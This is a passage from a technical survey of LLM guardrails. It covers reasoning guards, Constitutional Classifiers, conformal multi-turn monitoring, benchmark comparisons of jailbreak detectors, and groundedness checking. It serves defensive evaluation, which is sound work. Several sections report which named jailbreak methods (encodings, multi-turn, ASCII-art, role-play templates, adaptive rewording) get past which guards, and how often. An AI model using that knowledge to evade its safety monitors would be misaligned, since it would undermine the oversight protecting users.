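GPT-4o already had the correct label when it wrote each explanation, so GuardReasoner learned from arguments for a conclusion that was already fixed. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents a guard called ARBITER that considers both possible verdicts. ARBITER reads only the user's prompt. It writes the best case that the prompt is safe, then the best case that it is unsafe, and then a short comparison of the two. It then picks the stronger case and outputs a label, along with any words that make the prompt unsafe.

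The base model, an eight-billion-parameter Llama, generated its own reasoning for the training set, so the researchers did not need a larger model as a teacher. They trained only a small set of added weights, so retraining takes less compute.

Ordinary training would put most of the emphasis on the wrong part of this output. The two cases and the comparison can take up to 88 tokens, while the label takes only one or a few. If every token counted equally, the label would contribute only about 1% of the loss. Islam and colleagues therefore average the loss within each part of the output before adding the parts together:

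L = 0.1 L_reasoning + 0.5 L_winner + L_label + L_evidence + 0.1 L_format + 0.2 L_alignment

The last term pushes the comparison towards whichever case matches the correct label. The exact weights matter little, since F1 on a development set stayed between 87.0 and 88.7 when the researchers varied them.

Islam and colleagues took the version of ARBITER trained on WildGuard's dataset and tested it on WildJailbreak, which was not used in its training. It caught 96.15% of the harmful jailbreak prompts and flagged 7.62% of the harmless ones. WildTeaming produced the attack-style prompts in both datasets, so ARBITER had already been trained on the same style of attack, although Islam and colleagues describe this as a test on unfamiliar data.

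The reported precision of 99.17% also depends on the test set, which by these figures has about nine harmful prompts for every harmless one. If that ratio were reversed, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 58%.

ARBITER's false-positive rate depends heavily on the data. One version flagged 4.8% of harmless prompts in XSTest, a set of safe questions containing alarming words, but 38.45% of the harmless prompts in AEGIS2.0, a safety dataset from NVIDIA. A version trained on AEGIS2.0 flagged 13.48% of the same prompts. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of "unsafe".

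The value of the reasoning is also uncertain. When trained on WildGuard's data, the full ARBITER scored less than one point higher on WildGuard's test prompts than a version without reasoning that used ordinary training (88.87 against 87.95), and about three points lower on ToxicChat (68.76 against 71.92). When trained on AEGIS2.0 or ToxicChat, the full ARBITER scored higher on all three test sets, by 0.3 to 6.3 points.

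Each check took 0.664 seconds, ten times as long as a check without reasoning. The written comparison also isn't always a reliable explanation of the final label. Two annotators read the reasoning for 200 prompts and found that the label did not match the comparison's conclusion in about 15% of cases.

### Paired classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers address a narrower problem, universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that work on the vast majority of questions in a dangerous field such as chemical or biological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two guard models, one that reads the user's prompt and one that reads the response as the answering model writes it.

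Training starts with a "constitution", a written list of harmful and harmless types of content. The harmless list includes ordinary school science, so that the classifiers don't learn to block every mention of the subject. Sharma and colleagues turned the list into training data in several steps:

- A language model without safety training wrote questions for each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
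- Another model removed any refusals that had slipped in.
- Automated tools translated and paraphrased the examples and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks.
- A language model generated new attacks from descriptions of known kinds.
- The researchers added harmless prompts collected from contractors.

When the threat changes, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new data, without waiting for people to label thousands of examples. The harmless half of the list has the same purpose as the harmless look-alikes in WildGuard's training set. Sharma and colleagues later reduced false alarms partly by expanding that half.

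The output classifier has to judge a response before it is complete. After each token, it estimates the probability that the full response will turn out to be harmful, and it stops the response if the estimate passes a threshold. For a response of T tokens t₁ … t_T with the label y, its loss is

L = λ L_next + Σₖ BCE(y, p(y = 1 | t₁ … tₖ)), with k running from 1 to T

BCE is the cross-entropy loss for a yes-or-no label. L_next is the usual loss for predicting the next token, which keeps the model close to its original training, and λ sets its weight. During training, Sharma and colleagues gradually replaced the estimate at each token with the highest estimate so far. This matches how the classifier is used, since a single high score ends the response.

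They tested a prototype through a bug-bounty programme, which offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part. They estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

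However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would make it unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version with a different constitution that covered only chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. In automated tests, the guarded model blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts whose types had been left out of the training data, compared with 14% for the same model without the classifiers.

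The red-teaming result and the low refusal rate therefore come from different systems. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, the refusal rate was about 1.74%. The resulting system blocked more of the attacks recorded against the prototype than the prototype had, but nobody had designed those attacks to defeat the new system.

Further testing showed that the output classifier can misjudge a response whose meaning depends on the prompt, because it never sees the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe two kinds of attack that got past the paired classifiers, reconstruction attacks and output obfuscation. They replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the response together with the prompt.

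The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run, so Cunningham and colleagues added a cheap first stage that checks all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the expensive classifier. The first stage can afford many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything itself. In the final version, the first stage is a small probe that reads the answering model's internal activations, so only the second stage is a separate guard model. The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and the system then combines the two raw scores:

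z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

Red teamers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as "high-risk" if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Refusals in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
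| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe plus exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in compute. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but they measured 0.073% for the older design themselves, which makes the improvement in refusal rate much smaller. The final system also refuses slightly more often than the two versions before it.

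The security results are based on very few successful attacks. Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk attack. At the two-stage system's rate, they would have found one or two in the same number of attempts, so the test can't show that the final system is safer than the two-stage system. Even at the original pair's rate, they would have found only three or four.

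No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two systems. But experts outside the programme did find some for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty participants can therefore spend thousands of hours without finding attacks that a determined specialist would find.

### Detectors that follow a whole conversation

A long conversation gives a guard many chances both to catch a jailbreak and to raise a false alarm. Showing the guard the whole conversation doesn't necessarily help. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) found that Llama Guard 3 did worse at judging responses on five of six datasets when it was shown the earlier turns.

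Conf-Guard is a layer around an existing guard. After each turn, it scores the conversation so far, with low scores meaning danger. If the score falls to a threshold λ or below, it ends the conversation and withholds the response that triggered the stop. Its main contribution is a way to choose λ with conformal prediction, a statistical method, so that the system stops a stated share of attacks.

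To set λ, the developer needs *n* malicious conversations Z₁ … Zₙ. For each one, someone has to mark τᵢ*, the last turn before the first unsafe response. Let τ(Zᵢ, λ) be the last turn that the user would see with threshold λ. Conf-Guard stops conversation *i* in time if τ(Zᵢ, λ) ≤ τᵢ*. If the developer wants to stop a share γ of attacks, Conf-Guard picks the lowest threshold λ̂ that stops at least (n + 1)γ of the *n* conversations in time. The guarantee for a new malicious conversation Zₙ₊₁ is then

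P( τ(Zₙ₊₁, λ̂) ≤ τ*ₙ₊₁ ) ≥ γ

With 60 conversations and a target of 90%, (n + 1)γ is 54.9, so the threshold must let Conf-Guard stop 55 of the 60 in time. With 15 conversations and a target of 95%, (n + 1)γ is 15.2, and no threshold can stop more than 15. Conf-Guard therefore ends every conversation before the first response, which preserves the guarantee but makes the chatbot useless. Zhang and colleagues stress that the guarantee does not limit false alarms, which depend on how well the score separates attacks from harmless conversations.

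The guarantee assumes that the *n* + 1 conversations are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. Turns within a conversation can still depend on each other, so an attacker may adapt from one message to the next. The guarantee also assumes that the developer chose the scoring method independently of these conversations. Training the guard on the calibration set would violate this assumption.

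Zhang and colleagues' score combines the existing guard's estimate of how likely the latest turn is to be a jailbreak with the turn's distance from the five most similar turns in a collection of harmless conversations. The collection needs to be varied, since harmless role-play would presumably look suspicious if the collection had no examples of it. Most of the guards they tested judge one turn at a time, and so does the distance measure. With those guards, Conf-Guard takes the whole conversation into account only by checking every turn against a threshold set for whole conversations.

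The researchers tested Conf-Guard on 78 combinations of guard, dataset and setting, and found no violation of its guarantee beyond what chance would explain. The guards included Nemotron-3.5-Content-Safety, a 2026 model from NVIDIA. In one test, they allowed each system to end 5% of harmless conversations and told the answering model to comply with requests. Attacks generated by GPT-4.1 succeeded 3.4% of the time with Conf-Guard and 3.8% with the best guard on its own. Attacks by human red teamers succeeded 47.2% of the time with Conf-Guard and 56.2% with the best guard on its own.

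Attackers change their methods once a guard starts to block them, so the exchangeability assumption is unlikely to hold for long. Zhang and colleagues simulated this by calibrating Conf-Guard on some attack strategies and testing it on others. Conf-Guard still stopped the guaranteed share of attacks in most cases, but not all.

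## What comparative tests of jailbreak detectors show

Developers usually test a guard on attacks much like those in its training data. Comparative tests run several guards on the same prompts. These prompts often include kinds of attack that a guard's developers did not plan for, and many guards do far worse on them. A guard's score also depends heavily on which attacks and harmless prompts the testers choose, and on what they count as a successful jailbreak.

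### Nine sets of attacks

The survey by Wang and colleagues includes a test of nine defences on two open answering models, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the older Vicuna-13b. Some of the nine are not guard models, including two that read gradients inside the answering model. The table below covers four guard models that read only the user's prompt, with Llama 3 as the answering model. The first four result columns are pass rates, and the last is the attack success rate with no guard.

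| Attack set | Prompts | Llama Guard | Prompt Guard | WildGuard | GuardReasoner | Success with no guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-the-wild prompts | 1,000 | 0.563 | 0.000 | 0.033 | 0.009 | 0.078 |
| Optimised (GCG) | 100 | 0.390 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.000 | 0.130 |
| Optimised (AutoDAN) | 100 | 0.480 | 0.420 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Model-generated (TAP) | 100 | 0.460 | 0.940 | 0.060 | 0.070 | 0.130 |
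| Model-generated (LLM-Fuzzer) | 100 | 0.680 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.020 | 0.490 |
| Disguised (DrAttack) | 100 | 0.840 | 0.940 | 0.500 | 0.360 | 0.100 |
| Bengali (MultiJail) | 315 | 0.952 | 1.000 | 0.797 | 0.349 | 0.044 |
| Multi-turn (ActorAttack) | 600 | 0.967 | 0.995 | 0.757 | 0.740 | 0.227 |
| Multi-turn (X-Teaming) | 100 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.960 | 0.910 |
| Average | | 0.704 | 0.597 | 0.352 | 0.280 | 0.237 |

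Prompt Guard has the most uneven results. It caught every in-the-wild prompt but missed at least 99.5% of the multi-turn and Bengali ones. The in-the-wild prompts come from a collection that Shen and colleagues published in 2023, and Meta trained Prompt Guard partly on public collections of jailbreaks, so its training data may have included some of these prompts. It probably missed the Bengali prompts because a harmful question in Bengali contains no attempt to override the model's instructions, which is mainly what Prompt Guard detects.

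The averages give each attack set equal weight, whatever its size. If every prompt counted equally, Prompt Guard's average would fall from 0.597 to about 0.50, because the set it handles perfectly is the largest. Llama Guard's average would rise slightly, and the other two would barely change.

Simple perplexity filtering did worst, with an average pass rate of 0.958. It caught some of the GCG prompts, which contain unreadable text, and none of the prompts in the other eight sets.

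All four guards let through most of the multi-turn attacks. Similarly, in *HE-Guardrail* (2026), three defences, including Llama Guard, let through between 98.5% and 99.8% of ActorAttack conversations. However, some multi-turn attacks are much easier to catch. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Llama Guard flagged 95% to 96% of inputs from Crescendo, an attack in which the requests gradually escalate. They explain that the conversation is openly harmful by the end.

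### Blocked prompts and prevented harm

Wang and colleagues measured attack success by having GPT-4o score each answer from 1 to 5 for how harmful and detailed it was, counting only a 5 as a success. With no guard, the average success rate against Llama 3 was 0.237. GuardReasoner, applied to prompts, was the best defence and lowered the rate to 0.135. It blocked 72% of the attack prompts but prevented only 43% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

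This is partly because many of the blocked prompts would have failed anyway. GuardReasoner stopped 65% of the Bengali prompts, for example, but their success rate fell only from 4.4% to 2.9%. Prompt Guard stopped none of them.

The other reason is X-Teaming, which succeeded 91% of the time with no guard and 92% with GuardReasoner. Across the other eight attacks, GuardReasoner reduced the average success rate by about three quarters, from 15.2% to 3.7%. A developer who expects mostly those eight could reasonably consider it quite effective.

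Guards also prevent more harm when the answering model is easier to jailbreak. GuardReasoner's pass rate with Vicuna was 0.274, almost the same as with Llama 3, but Vicuna complies with far more jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues report that GuardReasoner lowered the average jailbreak success rate against Vicuna from 0.649 to 0.156, while Prompt Guard lowered it to 0.343 and Llama Guard to 0.506. The 0.649 may be slightly too high, because the nine separate figures for unguarded Vicuna average 0.623.

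The two measures also diverge in *HE-Guardrail*. Llama Guard let through 38.7% of attacks, but only 7.1% succeeded. That low rate mostly isn't due to the guard, because only 11.0% succeeded without one.

### Guards on prompts and guards on responses

Wang and colleagues also tested three of the guards on responses. The guards' pass rates look much better there, but the two sets of figures measure different things.

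| Guard | Pass rate, prompts | Pass rate, responses | Attack success, prompts | Attack success, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.704 | 0.225 | 0.227 | 0.225 |
| WildGuard | 0.352 | 0.158 | 0.143 | 0.158 |
| GuardReasoner | 0.280 | 0.141 | 0.135 | 0.141 |

The pass rate of a guard that reads prompts includes every jailbreak prompt it misses, while the pass rate of a guard that reads responses includes only the harmful answers it lets through. Suppose 100 jailbreak prompts reach a model that refuses 80 of them and gives harmful answers to the other 20. A guard that never flags anything would have a pass rate of 100% if it read the prompts but 20% if it read the responses, even though the user would receive the same 20 harmful answers either way.

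For responses, the pass rate and the attack success rate are therefore the same number. The attack success rate is a fairer way to compare checking prompts with checking responses. By that measure, Llama Guard was barely more effective on responses than on prompts, while WildGuard and GuardReasoner were slightly more effective on prompts.

### False alarms, delay and memory

Wang and colleagues measured false positives on 805 ordinary instructions and on 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound toxic. The highest false positive rate on OR-Bench was 22.1%, for a version of SelfDefend, which uses a second language model to look for harmful passages in the prompt. The highest rate on ordinary instructions was 8.3%, for GradientCuff, a gradient-based defence.

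WildGuard raised fewer false alarms when it was given the response as well as the prompt. It flagged more than 10% of the OR-Bench prompts when given only the prompt, and less than 5% when given both. A harmless response makes it easier to judge a question that sounds dangerous.

A guard on responses has to wait for the answer, so it adds more delay than the same guard on prompts. A guard on prompts can save time, because the system doesn't generate answers to blocked prompts. Most of the defences added no more than half a second. GuardReasoner and GradientCuff were the slowest, and GuardReasoner also used the most memory. Prompt Guard added almost no delay and used almost no extra memory.

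Wang and colleagues scored 13 set-ups by weighting attack success, pass rate, delay, memory and false positives equally. Prompt Guard came first, although it let through 60% of attacks on average. GuardReasoner, when used to check prompts, came last, although it stopped the most attacks. Delay and memory make up two fifths of the score, which may suit a developer with little hardware but not one whose main concern is dangerous answers. Wang and colleagues say the best choice depends on the application.

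### Three very different false-positive rates

Other tests of the first Prompt Guard found very different false alarm rates. Xin and colleagues paired each of 417 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, such as a request for a tutorial on the history of bomb technology. Prompt Guard flagged all 417 harmless requests, while Llama Guard flagged 6% and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 5%.

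*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same version of Prompt Guard on 1,000 harmless prompts written by ChatGPT. Prompt Guard flagged only 0.6% of them, Llama Guard 4 flagged 0.1%, and OpenAI's tool flagged 2.2%. These prompts were much easier to recognize as harmless. One asked for an email to a professor requesting more time for homework. Only 100 involved role-play.

The gap between 0.6% and 100% may come from how Xin and colleagues read the guard's three labels, since the difficulty of the prompts can hardly explain it. Only the jailbreak score is meant for users' prompts. If they also counted the injection label as a detection, nearly any request could have been flagged.

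Xin and colleagues report that at least one filter can detect nearly every kind of jailbreak they tested, but a filter that flags everything would do so too. They have better evidence from their tests of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that they used as a guard on both prompts and responses. In most tests, o3 let through less than 5% of attacks. It flagged 14% of the harmless requests, and each check took 7.22 seconds and cost about one cent.

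A larger and more recent test tried to separate harmful requests from suspicious wording. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) compared 33 systems, including five dedicated detectors of jailbreaks or prompt injections. They put harmful and harmless requests into jailbreak-style prompts and labelled each prompt by whether the request was harmful. Every dedicated jailbreak detector flagged more than 25% of the harmless prompts on average. Lakera Guard, which had the highest recall of these detectors, caught 95.3% of the attacks but flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts.

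General-purpose language models did better than dedicated detectors when Waibl and colleagues prompted them to act as guards, with a median false-positive rate of 14.2% compared with 50.4%. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 15.9%. Its successor, GPT-5.4, had a lower false-positive rate (12.5%) but caught fewer attacks (86.4%). But the general-purpose models had median delays up to 37 times as long, and the closed ones cost ten to a hundred times as much.

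Some of Prompt Guard 2's false alarms would count as correct detections under Meta's definition of a malicious prompt, which differs from the one used in this test. Its average false-alarm rate exceeds 25% only because of one of the four test sets, in which all the harmless prompts are variations on a single sentence. The general models had an advantage because they were asked about harm, the same criterion the researchers used to label the prompts.

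Hardly any detector could read requests drawn as ASCII art, pictures made of typed characters. Median recall was 11.6%, and the two detectors that caught most of these attacks also flagged most of the harmless ASCII art.

### What one guard misses and another catches

Chang and colleagues ran over 1,400 jailbreak prompts against three older answering models. They chose models with weak safety training so that stopping the attacks would depend mostly on the guards. With ChatGLM3-6B as the target, Prompt Guard caught 53.5% of the attacks, OpenAI's moderation tool 39.6% and Llama Guard 4 72.0%. Prompt Guard checked only prompts, while the other two also checked responses.

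Prompt Guard and Llama Guard 4 failed on different attacks:

| Attack | Prompt Guard | OpenAI moderation | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play template (AIM) | 100% | 55.2% | 49.0% |
| Role-play template (DevMode) | 100% | 40.4% | 64.8% |
| Encoded text | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Encoding combined with other methods | 0% | 0% | 96.7% |
| WildJailbreak prompts | 43.8% | 49.2% | 54.0% |

A developer could run both guards and block a prompt if either flagged it. The pair would catch at least 96.7% of the attacks in each of the first four rows, and its false-positive rate on Chang and colleagues' easy harmless prompts would be at most 0.7%. On WildJailbreak, the guaranteed minimum is only 54.0% of attacks. The pair would catch more if the two guards missed different prompts, but the published rates don't show whether they did.

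Chang and colleagues' GuardrailAgent caught 93.9% of the attacks on ChatGLM3-6B, with a false-positive rate of 1.6%. It uses a language model to compare each prompt with stored jailbreaks and with summaries of research papers about attacks. It also compares responses with examples of jailbroken ones. The 93.9% is mostly a result for known kinds of attack, because some of the stored jailbreaks come from the same attack methods as the test prompts and some of the summaries describe those methods. The system is also slow, taking 6.8 seconds to check a prompt and 3.6 seconds to check a response.

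A second check on the response recovered surprisingly little. Chang and colleagues selected the jailbreak prompts that had actually drawn harmful answers from ChatGLM3-6B, and measured how many of the missed prompts each system caught at the output:

| System | Missed at the prompt | Share of those caught at the response | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 56.2% | 3.1% | 45.5% |
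| Llama Guard 4 | 40.8% | 13.7% | 64.8% |
| GuardrailAgent | 13.7% | 15.9% | 88.5% |

Llama Guard 4's response check caught about one in seven of the attacks that its prompt check had missed. The same model performs both checks, so it may miss the same attacks both times. AutoDefense, a system that reads only responses, caught 47.3% of the harmful answers in this set. That figure isn't directly comparable, because it includes attacks that a prompt check would already have removed, but it suggests that a different kind of guard on the response might catch more.

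### Jailbreaks from new sources

A guard that detects known attacks well can still miss a method that appears after its release. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, October 2026) describes a monitor that checks a stream of attack prompts for signs of a new method. The monitor works alongside an ordinary guard and reads the answering model's internal representation of each prompt, so developers can use it only with a model whose internals they can access.

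For each known attack source *k*, the monitor measures how far a new prompt *x* lies from the typical prompts of that source. It then compares this distance with those of *n*ₖ stored prompts from the same source:

pₖ(x) = (1 + number of stored prompts at least as far away) / (nₖ + 1)

If 4 of 99 stored prompts are at least as far away, pₖ is 5/100, or 0.05. A low value means source *k* is an unlikely origin for the prompt. One low value may be due to chance, so a version of the monitor called Persist-3 averages −log pₖ over the last ten prompts for each known source. It keeps the lowest average, which belongs to the source that best fits the prompts. If this average stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row, the monitor raises an alarm and sends every later prompt in the stream for stricter review.

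Qian and colleagues used eleven attack sources and treated each in turn as the unknown one. Persist-3 detected the switch to the new source in 45.8% of streams. A second version, which accumulates evidence over the whole stream, detected it in 64.8%. Both performed worst on new attacks that resembled a known one.

They then replayed recorded attacks on Llama-2-7B-chat and counted only those that had originally succeeded. Prompt Guard 2 alone blocked 30.4% of them. Adding Persist-3 raised this to 37.4%, and adding the second version raised it to 40.0%.

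The 30.4% is far below the 97.5% recall that Meta reports for Prompt Guard 2, but the novelty of the attacks may not explain the gap. The streams began with a known source and then switched to a new one, so the figure covers both. In streams that contained only known sources, Prompt Guard 2 flagged almost the same share of all prompts, 31.0%. Many of the attacks came from optimisation or automated search, and may not contain the explicit attempts to override instructions that Prompt Guard 2 is designed to detect.

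With Prompt Guard 2, the monitor also sent an extra 12.1% to 16.1% of prompts for review, and only five or six of every 100 extra reviews stopped an attack that would have succeeded. This calculation assumes that review always prevents the harmful answer. The streams contained no harmless prompts, so the test doesn't measure how often the monitor would react to a change in what ordinary users ask about.

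### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Most of these results come from fixed prompts or from attacks that adapt to the answering model but not to the guard. X-Teaming revises its prompts during an attack, but it succeeded about as often with most guards as with no guard, so its results provide little evidence about how well an attacker can learn to avoid a detector.

Attackers who know a detector and adapt to it evade it much more often than results on fixed test sets suggest. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests with published jailbreaks, but cites earlier work on what it considers a stronger threat, in which attackers optimised their prompts to evade detectors that read a model's internals.

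Developers usually respond with layered defences, monitoring and rapid retraining. With layered defences, an attacker has to get the same prompt past every check. Chang and colleagues tested this by rewording 1,440 jailbreak prompts to avoid GuardrailAgent's stored examples. Of these, 232 got past the comparison with stored examples, 48 also got past the rest of the prompt check, and 20 ended in a successful jailbreak. The rewording targeted only the comparison with stored examples, so an attacker who optimised against the whole system would probably do better.

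When monitoring reveals a new attack, developers can add examples of it to the guard. Chang and colleagues started GuardrailAgent with no stored prompts and let it add jailbreaks that its response check had caught. Its recall on prompts rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attack prompts. It learned fixed templates almost perfectly from a few examples, but improved much less on TAP and PAIR, two automated attacks that vary their wording. It also couldn't learn from attacks that both its prompt check and its response check missed.

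Adapting a detector to the attacks it will face can make it much more accurate. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026), a detector adapted to each of four test sets was 9.4 to 24.0 percentage points more accurate than Llama Guard 3, which was not adapted to them. This supports rapid retraining, but it is also a reason to distrust a detector's high scores on a test set it has been adapted to, because attackers can use prompts unlike those in it.

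### What counts as a successful jailbreak

A model can comply with a jailbreak and still give the attacker nothing useful. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, describe answers that accept a harmful request but argue against it, drift to another subject, repeat themselves or get the facts wrong. In one example, a model asked about making an explosive confidently gives a false temperature. A test that only searches for refusal phrases would count this answer as a successful jailbreak.

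Mei and colleagues propose a stricter procedure. It first checks whether the answer complies, then whether it is coherent and relevant, and finally whether it would work. For the last check, it runs generated code in an isolated environment and compares technical instructions with reference answers from human experts.

Many automated judges are less reliable. *JailMeter* (2026) compared eight methods of deciding whether a jailbreak had succeeded. The language-model judge from HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, had a recall of 80.8% but a precision of only 52.7%, so nearly half of the answers it labelled as successful jailbreaks were not. Together with its accuracy of 79.7%, these figures imply that the judge labelled about 34% of the answers in the test as successes, when only about 22% were.

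An error of this size could easily change the ranking of two guards. It could also make a guard look worse than it is, if the answers that get through are mostly useless. Wang and colleagues count only the highest score, which probably excludes many weak answers, but GPT-4o may still give a 5 to detailed instructions that don't work.

Usefulness to the attacker isn't always the right test, however. Wrong instructions for handling a dangerous chemical can injure the person who follows them, and a racist message can do harm even if it is inaccurate. A failed answer may also help an attacker find a better prompt. If a customer tricks a shop's chatbot into promising a refund against the rules, the attack has succeeded as soon as the customer receives the promise.

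## How groundedness detectors check an answer against its documents

A groundedness detector decides whether a text supports a claim. Researchers had studied this problem for years before RAG, as textual entailment or natural language inference. An entailment model reads two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise supports the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or leaves it open (neutral).

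*TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a news report that the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly has died aged 92. A summary that gives her age as 87 contradicts the report. The statement "Schlafly had a law degree" is true but would be neutral, because the report doesn't mention her education.

To check generated text, a developer uses the source as the premise and the generated text as the hypothesis, and merges the "contradiction" and "neutral" labels into a single "unsupported" label. Honovich and colleagues apply the same standard as groundedness, but exempt opinions and small talk, such as a chatbot's "Happy to help!"

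### Entailment models

Honovich and colleagues tested 12 automatic checks on 11 datasets with human labels. One of the best was T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters. They had trained it on ANLI, a set of entailment examples that people wrote to fool earlier models. According to *mFACE* (2022), ANLI has 162,000 examples, and the trained T5 reads the document followed by the generated text, then outputs a single token meaning "entailment" or "no entailment".

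Researchers still use this design as a baseline. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) uses a T5 of the same size, trained on six datasets instead of ANLI. The choice of training data seems to matter most for small models. In *A synthetic data approach for domain generalization of NLI models* (2024), training on artificial entailment examples raised the average score on the *TRUE* datasets by 6.9% for the smallest T5 and 2.0% for the largest, compared with the best existing dataset for each.

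Entailment datasets don't look much like the text that language models write, so Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *WeCheck*, trained a detector on real model outputs, mostly summaries and dialogue replies. The detector, a DeBERTa encoder with 435 million parameters, reads a source and a generated text and outputs the probability that the source supports the text.

The outputs had no human labels, so Wu and colleagues labelled them with three existing checkers. A statistical model estimates each checker's accuracy from how often the checkers agree, then combines their labels. Suppose checkers with estimated accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7 label an output as supported, and a third with an accuracy of 0.6 labels it as unsupported. If their errors are independent and both labels are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the output is supported is

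(0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.86

WeCheck learns to predict a score of 0.86 instead of a plain yes. The assumption that the checkers are independent is doubtful, because two of the three were entailment models. This may not matter much, since averaging the checkers' scores gave nearly the same AUC (0.839 instead of 0.848).

On nine of the *TRUE* datasets, WeCheck had an average AUC of 0.848, compared with 0.815 for the 11-billion-parameter T5. Wu and colleagues first trained WeCheck on ordinary entailment data, which alone gave an AUC of 0.803. When they skipped that stage, the final AUC fell to 0.685. Training on real outputs therefore improved the entailment model but could not replace entailment training. WeCheck had a small advantage in this test because some of its training examples came from the same paraphrase dataset as one of the nine test sets.

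### Checking one claim at a time

An answer with several sentences can be mostly right, so many detectors check each sentence or claim separately. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, treat each sentence as a claim. Their detector M reads one document and one claim and returns a score between 0 and 1. A claim needs only one supporting document, so the score of claim cᵢ is its highest score across the documents D₁, D₂ and so on:

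sᵢ = maxⱼ M(Dⱼ, cᵢ)

MiniCheck counts a claim as supported if its score is above 0.5.

A single sentence can still contain several facts. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, according to a summary of a radio interview, some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the interview, the expert disagrees about labour but accepts the point about weather. A detector has to separate the claim about weather from the claim about labour, and compare remarks from different parts of the interview.

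Tang and colleagues used GPT-4 to create about 14,000 training examples that require this kind of reading. Some of the examples started from claims written by people. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only in combination. If the fact was that a bridge opened in 1932, the sentences could be "The bridge opened a year after the town hall burned down" and "The town hall burned down in 1931". GPT-4 then wrote a document that included all the sentences. To make an unsupported example, it wrote another document with one of the sentences left out.

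For the rest, the researchers started with real documents. They had GPT-4 summarise part of a document, then removed sentences from that part one at a time and checked which facts still had support. Both methods pair the same claim with similar documents, some that support it and some that don't, so the detector can't get the label right from the claim's wording alone. Harmless look-alikes serve the same purpose in a jailbreak detector's training data.

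The largest MiniCheck model in the paper is a version of T5 with 770 million parameters. Tang and colleagues trained it on the new examples and 21,000 difficult ones from ANLI. It averaged 74.7% balanced accuracy, compared with GPT-4's 75.3%, on LLM-AggreFact, a collection they assembled from ten human-labelled datasets. Checking the 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

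The same base model scored only 61.4% after training on all of ANLI, and an 11-billion-parameter T5 trained on 1.7 million entailment examples scored 61.0%. Tang and colleagues also found that adding more of ANLI to MiniCheck's training data didn't help. So most of MiniCheck's advantage probably comes from the synthetic examples.

Splitting sentences further, into single facts, raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy by only 0.3 points, lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4 points, and multiplied the cost by two to four. Splitting does help a developer locate an error within a sentence, because MiniCheck returns only a score for the whole sentence.

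### Combining the scores

The developer still needs one decision about the whole answer. Suppose a museum's web page contains this text: "The museum is open from Tuesday to Sunday and opens at 10 a.m. Adult tickets cost £12. Children under 16 enter free. The café is on the second floor." A chatbot answers a visitor in three sentences: "The museum opens at 10 a.m. from Tuesday to Sunday. Adult tickets cost £12, and anyone under 18 enters free. The café is on the second floor."

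The answer contains five claims. A detector might score them like this:

| Claim | Score |
|---|---|
| The museum opens at 10 a.m. | 0.98 |
| It is open from Tuesday to Sunday. | 0.97 |
| Adult tickets cost £12. | 0.96 |
| Anyone under 18 enters free. | 0.05 |
| The café is on the second floor. | 0.97 |

The average score is 0.79, so a detector that uses the average with a threshold of 0.5 passes the answer, and a family with a 17-year-old gets the wrong price. A detector that uses the lowest score, 0.05, blocks the answer.

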